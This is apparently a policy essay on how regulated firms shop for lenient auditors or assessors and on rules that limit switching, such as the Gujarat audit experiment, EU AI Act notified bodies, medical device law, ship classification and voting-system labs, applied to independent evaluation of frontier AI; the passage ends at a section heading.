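Factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, prohibited a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

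The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days.
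- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the ordinary system. The auditors at those factories had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

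Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the true figure was about 56%, based on the repeat readings. So about 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance. For particles in the air, auditors placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. They reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, when 59% were.

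The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat visits found.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory the researchers had assigned it to than at one that had hired it. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than merely replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the stricter comparison with repeat readings, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

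This within-firm result looks much more like catering than shopping. Factories did not need to search for a uniquely lenient auditor, because audit firms capable of accurate work reported falsely for clients that hired them. A ban on changing auditors after an adverse report would rarely have applied, at least for particles, because auditors wrote so few adverse reports.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. More accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them, and its penalties probably explain why the dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator rarely took severe action against a factory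 slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time.

#### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the factory's choice of auditor. The new system introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together for every factory in it, and added bonuses for all of them in the second year. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed other groups of factories that received only some of these changes, and they judged their sample too small to divide further.

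Even with more factories, the effects of the individual parts might not have summed to their combined effect, because each part depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract more work even if a central fund paid them. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody repeated their readings, a factory could bribe its auditor. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution, even an auditor with no conflict of interest would be tempted to invent the readings.

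Some evidence helps separate the effects of the new system's parts. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, after allowing for the trend. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Under the ordinary system, auditors also became more accurate after a surprise repeat visit to one of their clients, so checking may have helped even where factories still chose their auditor. Neither result comes from randomly assigning that part alone, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on checking tentative.

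Assignment also went further than a bar on switching would, because it took away the factory's first choice of auditor as well as its power to dismiss one. Under a bar on switching alone, a developer could still pick its first evaluator freely and would keep much of the influence that the Gujarat factories lost. The experiment's large effect is therefore not an estimate of what such a bar would achieve.

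Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors and could weaken over time if the people who repeat the readings begin to collude with auditors. An AI test would also be harder to repeat than a pollution reading. The engineering colleges used the same methods and equipment as the auditors, but two AI evaluators may differ in methods, access and computing budget.

### How far AI evaluators resemble credit rating agencies

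Critics of private AI assessment often point to the rating agencies. Scholl makes the comparison in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, responding to proposals for government-licensed private verifiers. An AI developer could choose its verifier and, if certified, gain partial protection from legal liability. Scholl points out that governments had certified the rating agencies too. An agency that refused a doubtful AAA rating lost business immediately, while the penalties for generous ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

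His account emphasises shopping, in which banks took rejected products to a more compliant agency. Griffin and colleagues' evidence suggests that catering was at least as important, which makes the comparison more worrying for AI. A record of every switch between evaluators would reveal most shopping, but it would not reveal an evaluator softening its conclusions to keep a developer's goodwill.

The conflict of interest is also similar. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems across many industries and finds clear precedents for auditors being compromised because the audited company selected or paid them. AI evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access.

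Slow feedback is another common feature. Becker and Milbourn note that defaults are infrequent and may come years after a rating, so investors take a long time to learn which agency was accurate. The problem is probably worse for AI. Thousands of bonds eventually default or pay out, but there are few frontier models from which to judge an evaluator's record, and a dangerous one may cause no disaster for years, or ever.

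But a favourable assessment is worth much less to most AI developers than an AAA rating was to a bank. Regulations and contracts restricted many pension funds and other investors to highly rated bonds, so a product without the right rating was hard to sell. Frontier developers can usually release a model without a favourable assessment. The proposals that Scholl criticises would narrow this difference by giving certified developers liability protection.

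The rating agencies were also large businesses competing for market share in a boom. Moody's annual revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007. Several leading AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff joined because they worry about AI risk, and most have more potential work than they can do, so they may be less willing to give up accuracy to win another contract. But this difference could shrink as commercial firms enter the field, and the studies of garages and of opinions on internal controls suggest that competition can make leniency more attractive.

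AI evaluators also differ from rating agencies in how much information they can get. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, whereas outside assessors of AI products often struggled to get it. An AI evaluator that misses a danger may have been lenient, or it may have had only four days and no access to the model's internals. The rating agencies had detailed information on the assets behind each CDO, so their mistakes are easier to attribute to their judgment and incentives.

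Researchers would also find it much harder to detect catering by AI evaluators. Griffin and colleagues could compare two agencies that had rated hundreds of the same products on the same scale, then check both sets of ratings against later downgrades. AI evaluators use different tests, often examine different risks, and rarely publish a verdict on a common scale. If an evaluator gradually became more lenient, outsiders might not have enough comparable results to notice.

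## EU product-safety rules on applying to more than one assessor

European product law lets a manufacturer choose and pay its assessor, as the Gujarat factories did, but restricts applications to more than one. Before selling certain products in the European Union, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the product meets legal requirements. For many riskier products, an organisation called a notified body must examine the product or how the manufacturer makes it. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies, but many are private companies that compete for customers.

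The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this system to AI. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. The Act contains one explicit safeguard, a declaration that a company must sign when it applies for an assessment. But the wording is short, and it is unclear whether the declaration covers a company that tries another body after one refuses.

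### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for "high-risk" AI systems, and many of those need no outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the procedure depends mainly on what the system is for. The Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, can assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. These are detailed technical rules that count as evidence of compliance. Otherwise, providers must go to a notified body under the procedure in Annex VII of the Act. For other sensitive uses, such as education and employment, providers always assess their own systems. AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical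 devices and lifts, goes through the assessment for those products, with parts of Annex VII added.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026 to amend the AI Act, expanded the parts of Annex VII that apply to AI in regulated products. The original text applied only the annex's rules on testing, on access to data and models, and on retraining. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that many product procedures involve no audit of the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. The amended text requires an assessment of that system under point 3 of Annex VII, which includes the declaration about other notified bodies, so the declaration now extends to AI in regulated products.

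Annex VII does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The AI Act has separate rules for those, and a voluntary Code of Practice accompanies them. A frontier developer would need a notified body only if it built certain high-risk systems on its model, such as software that identifies people from video.

A developer might not get to choose the notified body. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a biometric system based on it. The company applies to the Commission, which has a notified body do the assessment on its behalf. The company pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The amendments do not specify whether the company may propose a body, though the natural reading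 is that the Commission chooses.

This is closer to the Gujarat reform than anything else in the AI Act, because the assessor has less reason to fear losing the client. It lacks the central payment and repeat measurements that Gujarat used. It also covers few of the assessments that frontier developers now commission, since those mostly examine the models themselves.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use. Other providers that follow Annex VII can choose any notified body designated for their type of system.

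### From application to certificate

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of the system that the provider wants to sell. The provider applies for each examination and must state in writing each time that "the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body" (points 3.1 and 4.2).

The notified body can obtain much more access than most frontier AI evaluators do. The provider must give it full access to the system's training and test data where necessary for its work. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters.

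If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate, sometimes with conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying for a new assessment.

After a body issues a certificate, it carries out periodic audits, and the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Annex VII therefore ties a provider to its assessor to some extent after a favourable assessment, but it does not similarly require a provider to return to a body that refused a certificate.

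Article 44 limits certificates to four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products, after which the provider can seek renewal. It also entitles providers to appeal notified bodies' decisions, but does not specify who hears the appeal or how long it may take. A provider can therefore challenge a refusal it believes is mistaken without looking for another assessor. But if appeals are slow, or are heard by colleagues of the people who made the decision, applying elsewhere will often be more attractive.

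These rules have had little chance to operate. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 43 to 45 are in a different part of the Act and were not postponed, but they have little practical effect until the requirements apply. The amendments did not change the declarations, the appeal rule or the general freedom to choose a notified body.

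There may also be few bodies to choose from at first. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in *Artificial intelligance council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that countries might not be able to start designating AI notified bodies until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess medical AI. The 2026 amendments let some notified bodies that already assess regulated products assess the AI in those products in the meantime, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

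### Whether a refused provider can apply elsewhere

The declaration rules out parallel applications, because while body A is considering an application, the provider cannot truthfully declare to body B that no other body has received it.

Barring providers from applying to several bodies at once saves effort and avoids contradictory decisions, but it has a limited effect on false passes. A provider that can try several bodies has the same chance of getting an unsafe system through whether it applies to them together or one after another. However, applying in sequence takes longer, which may deter a provider in a hurry, and gives later assessors a chance to learn about earlier refusals.

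It is less clear whether the declaration also forbids a new application after a refusal. Read literally, it does, at least if the provider has changed nothing, because a refused application has still "been lodged". So has one that the provider withdrew before a decision. On this reading, the provider could appeal or return to the first body, but could not take the same application to another.

Read literally, the rule would also bind providers that passed. A company with a certificate from notified body A could never take the same system to notified body B, even if A doubled its prices or became too busy to do the work properly. That is hard to reconcile with Article 43, which lets the provider choose any notified body.

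The rest of Annex VII also favours a narrower reading. The drafters expressly tied providers to one body for later changes, which must go to the body that issued the certificate. The rule on retraining, by contrast, anticipates a new assessment after a refusal without specifying who should carry it out. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1, a standard EU product-assessment procedure from 2008. The drafters may therefore have given little thought to how it would apply to repeated assessments of AI.

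On balance, the declaration seems to me to cover only applications that are still pending, although its wording does not include that limit. The drafters of the AI Act could have added it by borrowing from EU medical-device law, which expressly forbids applying to another body "in parallel".

 
A provider that relied on it would be taking a legal risk until a court or the Commission settles the point.

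Even the literal reading might be easy to avoid, because it covers only "the same" application. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of "substantial modification" covers only changes made after a system is on the market or in use. The Act has no similar test for how much a provider must change a system between a refusal and its next application. An AI provider could produce a slightly different version of its system in an afternoon, whereas a lift manufacturer might need months to redesign a faulty brake.

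The declaration also does not prevent shopping before the first application. A provider can ask several notified bodies about their prices, timetables and methods, then apply to the one it expects to be most lenient. A provider of a biometric system that has been refused may also be able to assess the system itself if it later applies harmonised standards in full, since nothing in Annex VII clearly prevents this.

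### What other notified bodies learn about a refusal

A second assessor can do its job better if it knows what the first one decided. A product that has already failed an assessment is more likely to be unsafe, so the second assessor has good reason to examine it more closely.

Article 45 requires a notified body to tell the national authority responsible for it about any certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. The body must also tell other notified bodies about certificates it refuses, suspends or withdraws, and, if they ask, about those it issues. Article 45 also requires bodies that assess the same types of AI system to share relevant information about negative results.

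These duties are consistent with either reading of the declaration. If a refused provider may apply elsewhere, the notice warns the next body of the refusal, and if reapplying is barred, it helps that body spot a false declaration.

Article 45 covers certificates that a notified body withdraws but does not expressly cover applications that a provider withdraws. A provider that hears during the assessment that the notified body is likely to refuse could withdraw its application first, leaving no refusal to report. The duty to share information about negative results might cover some of these cases, but it is doubtful that an unfinished assessment has a result. This gap probably matters, since Lennox's research suggests that companies often drop an auditor just before an unfavourable opinion.

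The notices also go to authorities and other notified bodies, which must keep the information confidential, so someone who buys a certified system would not learn from the notices that another body had refused it. Article 45 does not require the second body to act on what it learns, such as by obtaining the first body's reasons or explaining why it disagrees.

### Medical devices and vehicles

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, deals more directly with repeated applications. Article 53, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, lets a manufacturer choose any notified body with the right designation but forbids applying to another body at the same time for the same assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, the notified body must inform the other notified bodies through an EU database.

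Article 53 also requires a manufacturer applying to a new body to declare whether it withdrew an earlier application, and to provide information about any earlier application for the same assessment that another body refused. A refused manufacturer can therefore try again elsewhere, but it must disclose the refusal. The rule is also evidence about the AI Act, because it shows that EU legislators were willing to allow a second attempt after a refusal when they addressed the question directly. Article 56 goes further by requiring notified bodies to record refused certificates in the database, where the public can see them.

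Article 58 covers manufacturers that voluntarily change their notified body. The manufacturer and the new body must make an agreement, which the old body joins where practicable. The agreement must set out when the old certificates become invalid, when the new body takes over, and how documents will be transferred. The old body withdraws its certificates on the agreed date. The manufacturer does not need to justify the change, and Article 58 does not expressly require the old body to pass on unresolved concerns.

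Regulation 2018/858, which covers the approval of cars and other road vehicles, allows a manufacturer to submit only one application for a particular type of vehicle, and in only one member state. On its face, this limits the total number of applications, not just overlapping ones, so it leaves less room than the AI Act for trying the same product elsewhere. But the manufacturer still decides which country to apply in, and can choose the authority it expects to be most accommodating. Public authorities grant these approvals and face less commercial pressure than private assessors, although a country may still want to attract or protect its car industry. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the AI Act's conformity assessments do not currently apply to AI in vehicles.

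### The scandals behind the device rules

Two episodes, which exposed different problems, damaged confidence in the older system for medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French authorities stopped sales in 2010, after many thousands of women had received the implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and repeatedly visited its factory, but it announced the visits in advance and PIP hid the substitution.

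PIP deceived its notified body, so it did not need to look for a more lenient one. A ban on changing notified bodies would not have helped, and a new body might even have asked questions that the old one had stopped asking. The more relevant reform was the 2017 regulation's requirement that notified bodies carry out unannounced inspections of manufacturers at least once every five years.

The second episode did involve the choice of assessor. In October 2012, the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph published an undercover investigation in which reporters posed as representatives of an invented manufacturer. They sought approval for a hip implant with serious design flaws, similar to those of a device its maker had already recalled, and found notified bodies willing to help. A real manufacturer could have done the same and then applied only to the most willing body. A ban on parallel applications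 would not have stopped this, and the manufacturer would have had no earlier refusal to disclose.

The Commission had proposed the new regulation a month earlier, so the investigation cannot have prompted it, but the investigation did add to the pressure for reform while legislators debated the proposal. The final law also tightened the designation and supervision of notified bodies. These changes were probably a better response to the investigation than Article 53, because they could remove lenient bodies from the market instead of making it harder for manufacturers to move between bodies.

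There is little direct evidence on whether Article 53 has reduced shopping. Its effect would be hard to isolate because it arrived with stricter supervision, unannounced inspections and new requirements for clinical evidence. Even if fewer manufacturers changed notified body after a refusal, the reason could be that the bodies had become more reluctant to refuse. In December 2025, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to simplify the device rules and reduce their burden. The proposal reflects concern about the cost of the whole system and is not evidence that the restrictions on applications failed.

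### One refused product under both laws

Suppose a company develops software that infers people's emotions from their faces and voices, and wants to sell it to shops once the AI Act's requirements apply. The company has not fully applied harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body to assess the software. Body A refuses a certificate because it finds that the software often misreads older people, few of whom were included in the training data.

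Body A must explain what was wrong with the data, report the refusal to its national authority and inform the other notified bodies. The company can appeal, but if it accepts the finding, it has to retrain the software before applying again. It can then return to A, which already knows what to check, or apply to body B. Because the software has changed, the company can plausibly declare that this is not the same application. B should know about the refusal from A's notice, but Annex VII does not require the company to mention it or hand over A's reasons.

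If the company had instead withdrawn its application the day before A's decision, it could have gone to B without retraining. It would have had to sign the declaration, which would be false on the literal reading. On the narrower reading, the company could have signed truthfully, and B might never find out about A's concerns.

If the company wants to sell the software to hospitals to help diagnose depression, the software becomes a medical device that needs a notified body. The 2026 amendments make clear that a system covered by both the AI Act and product rules follows the procedure for the product, so the company uses the medical-device procedure, which includes assessment against the AI Act's requirements.

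If assessor A refuses to pass the software, the company must disclose the refusal when it applies to assessor B. Withdrawing early no longer keeps the first attempt secret, because A must notify the other assessors and the company must also declare the withdrawal. B can ask for A's reasons and test whether the software still misreads older people. But B can reach its own conclusion, and it may pass the software if its standards are lower than A's.

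## Rules for changing assessor in other fields

EU device law lets a manufacturer refused by one assessor apply to another, as long as it discloses the refusal. Regulators elsewhere have used similar or stricter rules. Some require the client to disclose earlier assessments, and others require the old assessor to pass its files to the new one. One US agency must approve a change before it happens. The EU makes listed companies change auditor after a set number of years, whatever the auditor has found.

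### Disclosing the earlier assessment

When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must file a public notice under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days. The company cannot disclose the change in its annual report instead, even if that report is due within days, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley.

Item 304 of Regulation S-K sets out what the notice must contain. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left by choice, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change. It must also report any adverse or qualified opinion from the past two financial years, and any disagreement, even one since settled, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had remained unresolved.

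The company must ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account in the notice, and must file that letter publicly. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose this, according to staff guidance from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2008). Further SEC guidance extends the period for reporting disagreements to the day the auditor leaves, so a company cannot avoid disclosure by dismissing its auditor during a dispute.

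Item 304 also covers some shopping before a company switches auditors. If a company asked an audit firm how it would treat a disputed transaction, relied on the answer, and then hired that firm within roughly two years, it must disclose the consultation. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to disclose that it had sounded out an evaluator, or had it run a short preliminary test, before engaging it.

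These rules do not require the company to resolve the disagreement. It may hire an auditor who takes its side, as long as it discloses the dispute to investors. It can also change auditors before a disagreement arises, and Item 304 does not expressly require it to give a reason. The old auditor may prefer to write a bland letter rather than argue publicly with a former client. Lennox found opinion shopping among US companies in the late 1990s, when Item 304 already applied, so disclosure did not end the practice, although there might have been more of it without the rule.

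In US organic certification, farms and food companies choose among certifiers accredited by the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Section 205.401 of the rules, in eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification*, requires an applicant to name every certifier it has applied to before, with the year and outcome. If a certifier found that the applicant broke the rules, the applicant must include the written notice, where available, and describe what it has done to fix the problems, with evidence.

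The applicant discloses all this to the new certifier but not to the public. The new certifier must check that the applicant has documented its corrections, then treat the application as new and do its own inspection of the farm. A refused applicant can apply to any certifier at any time, but it cannot lawfully present itself as a first-time applicant.

Early withdrawal weakens the rule. An applicant that withdraws before the certifier issues a notice still has to name that certifier and give the outcome, but it has no written finding to hand over. The next certifier may learn only that an earlier application ended without a decision.

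The rule also relies on the applicant's honesty. A certifier can refuse certification immediately over a deliberate false statement, but only if it detects the statement is false. USDA planned a password-protected database where certifiers could look up applicants, which would have given them another source of information.

### The ethics-board rule the FDA dropped

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered a disclosure rule for medical research but rejected it. Before testing a new drug or device on people, researchers generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether the risks are acceptable and whether volunteers will understand them. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals, but others are businesses that charge for reviews.

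In 1998, the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of a few cases in which researchers or sponsors, unhappy with one institutional review board, had moved to another that did not know the first had been involved. In March 2002, the FDA asked for public comment on whether to require sponsors and researchers to tell a board about any earlier reviews. It withdrew the idea in January 2006, having concluded from the comments that board shopping either did not happen or was not a large enough problem to justify a rule.

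There is a reasonable case for that decision. Researchers often use more than one board for ordinary reasons, such as running a trial at several hospitals that each have their own. Requiring them to report every earlier review would have produced a lot of paperwork, mostly about routine approvals. A board might also defer to an earlier refusal instead of judging the study for itself, which would make one board's mistake harder to correct. If shopping was rare, these burdens would have fallen mostly on researchers who were not doing it.

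But the lack of reported cases in the comments was weak evidence that shopping was rare. A board that does not know about earlier reviews cannot tell that a sponsor is shopping, and a sponsor that is shopping has little reason to tell the FDA. Private AI assessments pose the same problem.

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the boards directly. Its investigators invented a company and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent a proposed study of the gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it because of the danger to patients, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the health department and advertised its services. A real research company asked it to approve a study.

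The investigation undermines part of the FDA's reasoning, because boards differed so much that a sponsor with a dangerous study could have gained a great deal by shopping among them. The only sponsor in the test was the GAO, so the investigation does not show how often real sponsors shopped, and the FDA could still have been right that few did.

The investigation is also weaker support for disclosure than it first appears. If a sponsor had tried the three boards in random order, it would have reached Coast first a third of the time, with no refusal to disclose. Otherwise, Coast would have learned of one or two refusals, which might have made it review the study more closely. But a sponsor that knew Coast was lenient would have gone there first and had no refusal to disclose. Closer supervision of the boards would have helped whichever board the sponsor tried first, and Coast closed soon after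 the investigation, following an FDA warning.

A narrower rule would have avoided much of the paperwork. Canada requires a company seeking permission for a drug trial to tell the health regulator, which can stop the trial, about any Canadian ethics board known to have refused the study and to give the board's reasons. The company does not have to report routine approvals. For AI, a duty to report only adverse assessments would also involve little paperwork, but developers could avoid it by withdrawing from an assessment early.

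### Handing over files and unresolved problems

Disclosure rules rely on the client to report unfavorable information about itself. Under a handover rule, the previous assessor provides that information instead. Shipping has used handover rules for many years.

A classification society inspects a ship's hull and machinery and certifies that they meet the society's technical rules. Insurers and governments rely on these certificates, but the shipowner chooses and pays the society. When a society finds a problem, it can impose a "condition of class", which requires the owner to make a repair or arrange an inspection by a certain date. An owner facing an expensive repair may be tempted to switch to a society that will not insist on it.

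The *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) covers shipowners who move a ship from one classification society to another. The owner can move without giving a reason, but must authorise the new society to obtain the ship's record from the old one. The new society has two working days to notify the old one of the request. The old society then has two working days to send a list of every overdue inspection and every condition of class, with due dates. Within a month, it must also provide the detailed inspection records, including measurements of how far the steel has corroded.

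The new society cannot issue even a temporary certificate until the owner has dealt with every overdue inspection and condition. If the ship is less than 15 years old, the new society can confirm that this work is done, but on an older ship the old society must do so. Conditions that are not yet due carry over with their original deadlines, and the new society must list them with its certificate.

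Suppose an 18-year-old tanker has an overdue repair to a corroded deck. If a new classification society could approve the repair, the owner might look for one that would accept a cheap patch. The IACS procedure prevents this by requiring the repair to satisfy the society that found the corrosion before the ship can transfer. The owner can still change societies afterwards.

The old society also stays involved for a while. The new society must report when and where each overdue problem was fixed and what was done. If the old society has clear grounds to think that the new one has not met its obligations, it must raise the matter and try to resolve it. The old society must also send on any findings from inspections carried out just before the transfer request, so an owner gains less by leaving at the last minute. The new society can also ask for records from societies that classed the ship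 years earlier.

The new society inspects the ship as well as using the file. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* describes entry inspections that become more demanding with the ship's age. For ships between five and ten years old, inspectors examine a sample of the ballast spaces, and from ten years a sample of the cargo spaces as well. A ship of 20 years or more needs a full inspection, including the underwater hull. Combining the old society's file with a new inspection protects against both a lenient new society and an old one that missed something.

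Owners can still get around the procedure. It binds only societies that submit to IACS's quality checks, so an owner could move to one that does not. An owner can also leave before an expected inspection, when there is no finding to transfer. And because only overdue problems block a transfer, an owner can leave while a repair is still months from its deadline, hoping the new society will be easier to satisfy.

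Liberia, which runs one of the world's largest ship registries, closed this last gap for its own ships. *Change of Class* (2025), a notice from LISCR, the company that manages the registry, requires the old society to close every condition of class before the new one issues a certificate, whatever the ship's age. If a condition cannot be closed in time, the registry must be told why. Without this exception, an old society could stop a customer from leaving by refusing to sign off a repair. IACS has also revised its procedure since 2021, and its *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) lists a version dated November 2024.

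A second set of transfer rules covers certificates for a company's internal procedures, such as quality control. Certifying these procedures resembles an audit of an AI developer's safety practices more closely than a ship inspection does. The rules are in the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Transfer of Accredited Certification of Management Systems* (2023), and accreditation bodies require the certifiers they accredit to follow them.

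Before taking over a certificate, the new certifier must review the previous certifier's audit reports, any unresolved failures, complaints about the company, and any current dealings the company has with regulators on legal compliance. It must also record why the company wants to switch certifiers. Before issuing its own certificate, it must verify that the company has corrected every major failure, and it must accept a plan for correcting the minor ones. It cannot take over a certificate it knows to be suspended.

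These rules also protect the client from its old certifier. The old certifier must supply the documents on request, and cannot suspend or withdraw a certificate because the client is leaving. If it suspends or withdraws a certificate without cause, or withholds information, its accreditation body can withdraw its accreditation. *IAF MD2* (2020), a bulletin from UKAS, the UK accreditation body, explains how certifiers and clients can complain. Without this protection, a certifier could make it hard for clients to leave, and a client might put up with poor work to keep its certificate.

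The review can be fairly light. Accredia (2017), the Italian accreditation body, points out that a visit to the company is compulsory only if the documents show a need for one. Even then, the visit is not a full audit. A new certifier that relies mainly on the old one's reports will miss whatever the old one missed, which is a problem if the old certifier was lenient.

A company with a bad record could avoid the handover by giving up its certificate and applying elsewhere as a new client. The transfer rules apply only to valid certificates, so they would not require the new certifier to obtain the old findings. The company would need a full initial audit, which costs more but may be worth it if its record is damaging enough. The transfer rules also don't cover a company that was refused its first certificate, because it has no certificate to transfer.

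A handover between AI evaluators would involve more sensitive material than handovers in other fields. The first evaluator's test questions lose their value if they reach the developer, and details of how a model helped with a biological weapon are dangerous in themselves. AI evaluators also have no common accreditation body that could discipline them for withholding files.

### Asking permission to change

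A manufacturer seeking US federal certification for a voting machine cannot change test laboratory unless a federal official agrees. Federal law does not require certification, but some states do. The manufacturer chooses a private laboratory accredited by the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the laboratory tests the system, and the EAC decides whether to certify it.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* says that a manufacturer cannot replace its chosen laboratory without written consent from the programme director. The director has sole discretion and can consent only if the manufacturer shows "good cause". The list of changes for the next version of the manual, attached to the Commission's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), includes no change to this rule.

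The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) enforced this rule early on. Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007) reports that the EAC stopped the process for Sequoia, a manufacturer that had applied with iBeta as its laboratory but listed two other laboratories as subcontractors. Brian Hancock, who ran the programme, wrote in a letter that the rule protects laboratories' independence and that "even the appearance of manufacturer influence" over testing was unacceptable. The EAC also told SysTest, one of the other laboratories, that it should have known about the rule, since the EAC had discussed it with SysTest's staff and had published Sequoia's choice of iBeta.

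Later decisions suggest what counts as good cause. After SysTest temporarily lost its accreditation in 2008, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission let Unisyn, another manufacturer, move to a different laboratory. The commission's *Approval of Change of VSTL* (2011) allowed a change because iBeta was no longer accredited. But later that year, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2011) refused to let Precise Voting switch between two accredited laboratories, reasoning that both were qualified to do the work.

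A request to change laboratories because of slow service is harder to judge. The laboratory may be badly run, or it may keep finding faults that the manufacturer takes a long time to fix. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large manufacturer, asked in 2010 to leave iBeta because progress on two of its systems had been slow. iBeta's *Information Relevant to the ES&S VSTL Change Request for Unity 5.0.0.0* (2010) gave the EAC the laboratory's account. An official who hears from both sides has some chance of telling which explanation is right.

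The permission rule applies from the moment the manufacturer chooses a laboratory, so it covers a manufacturer that tries to leave before a bad result. It also does not require a definition of an adverse finding, which would be difficult to write for AI evaluations that report only scores. However, the rule also restricts manufacturers that have no bad result to escape, and they can be stuck with a laboratory that is slow or expensive but still accredited.

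A voting system's unresolved problems still have to be fixed if its manufacturer leaves the test laboratory. The draft *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024) from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) requires laboratories to report every test failure directly to the EAC and manufacturers to correct every deficiency before certification. If a system is sent back because of a major design flaw, the manufacturer must also work out how its own quality checks missed the flaw, and it can apply again only when the EAC accepts its explanation. A system that the EAC has refused to certify must go through full testing again.

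Both versions of the manual also make it hard to dismiss a failed test as a practice run. Once the manufacturer and laboratory have signed a contract for certification testing, the EAC presumes that any test counts, apart from an initial check that the system is ready. AI developers and evaluators are not bound by such a presumption, so if an early test goes badly, they can agree to call it exploratory and leave it out of the published results.

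The manufacturer still chooses its first laboratory, so it can shop before it signs a contract. After a refusal, it may be able to name a different laboratory in a new application, because the manual's provisions on reapplying do not require it to return to the old one. But the EAC would know about the earlier failures, and because it approves the new laboratory's test plan, it could insist that the plan include tests for them.

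This system depends more on the EAC's role than on the wording of the rule. The EAC accredits the laboratories, receives their results and issues the certificate, so it can judge a request to change laboratory without relying on the manufacturer's account. Most frontier AI assessments have no equivalent body, and a developer's promise to change evaluator only for good cause would mean little if the developer decided what counted as good cause.

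### Forcing a change after a fixed period

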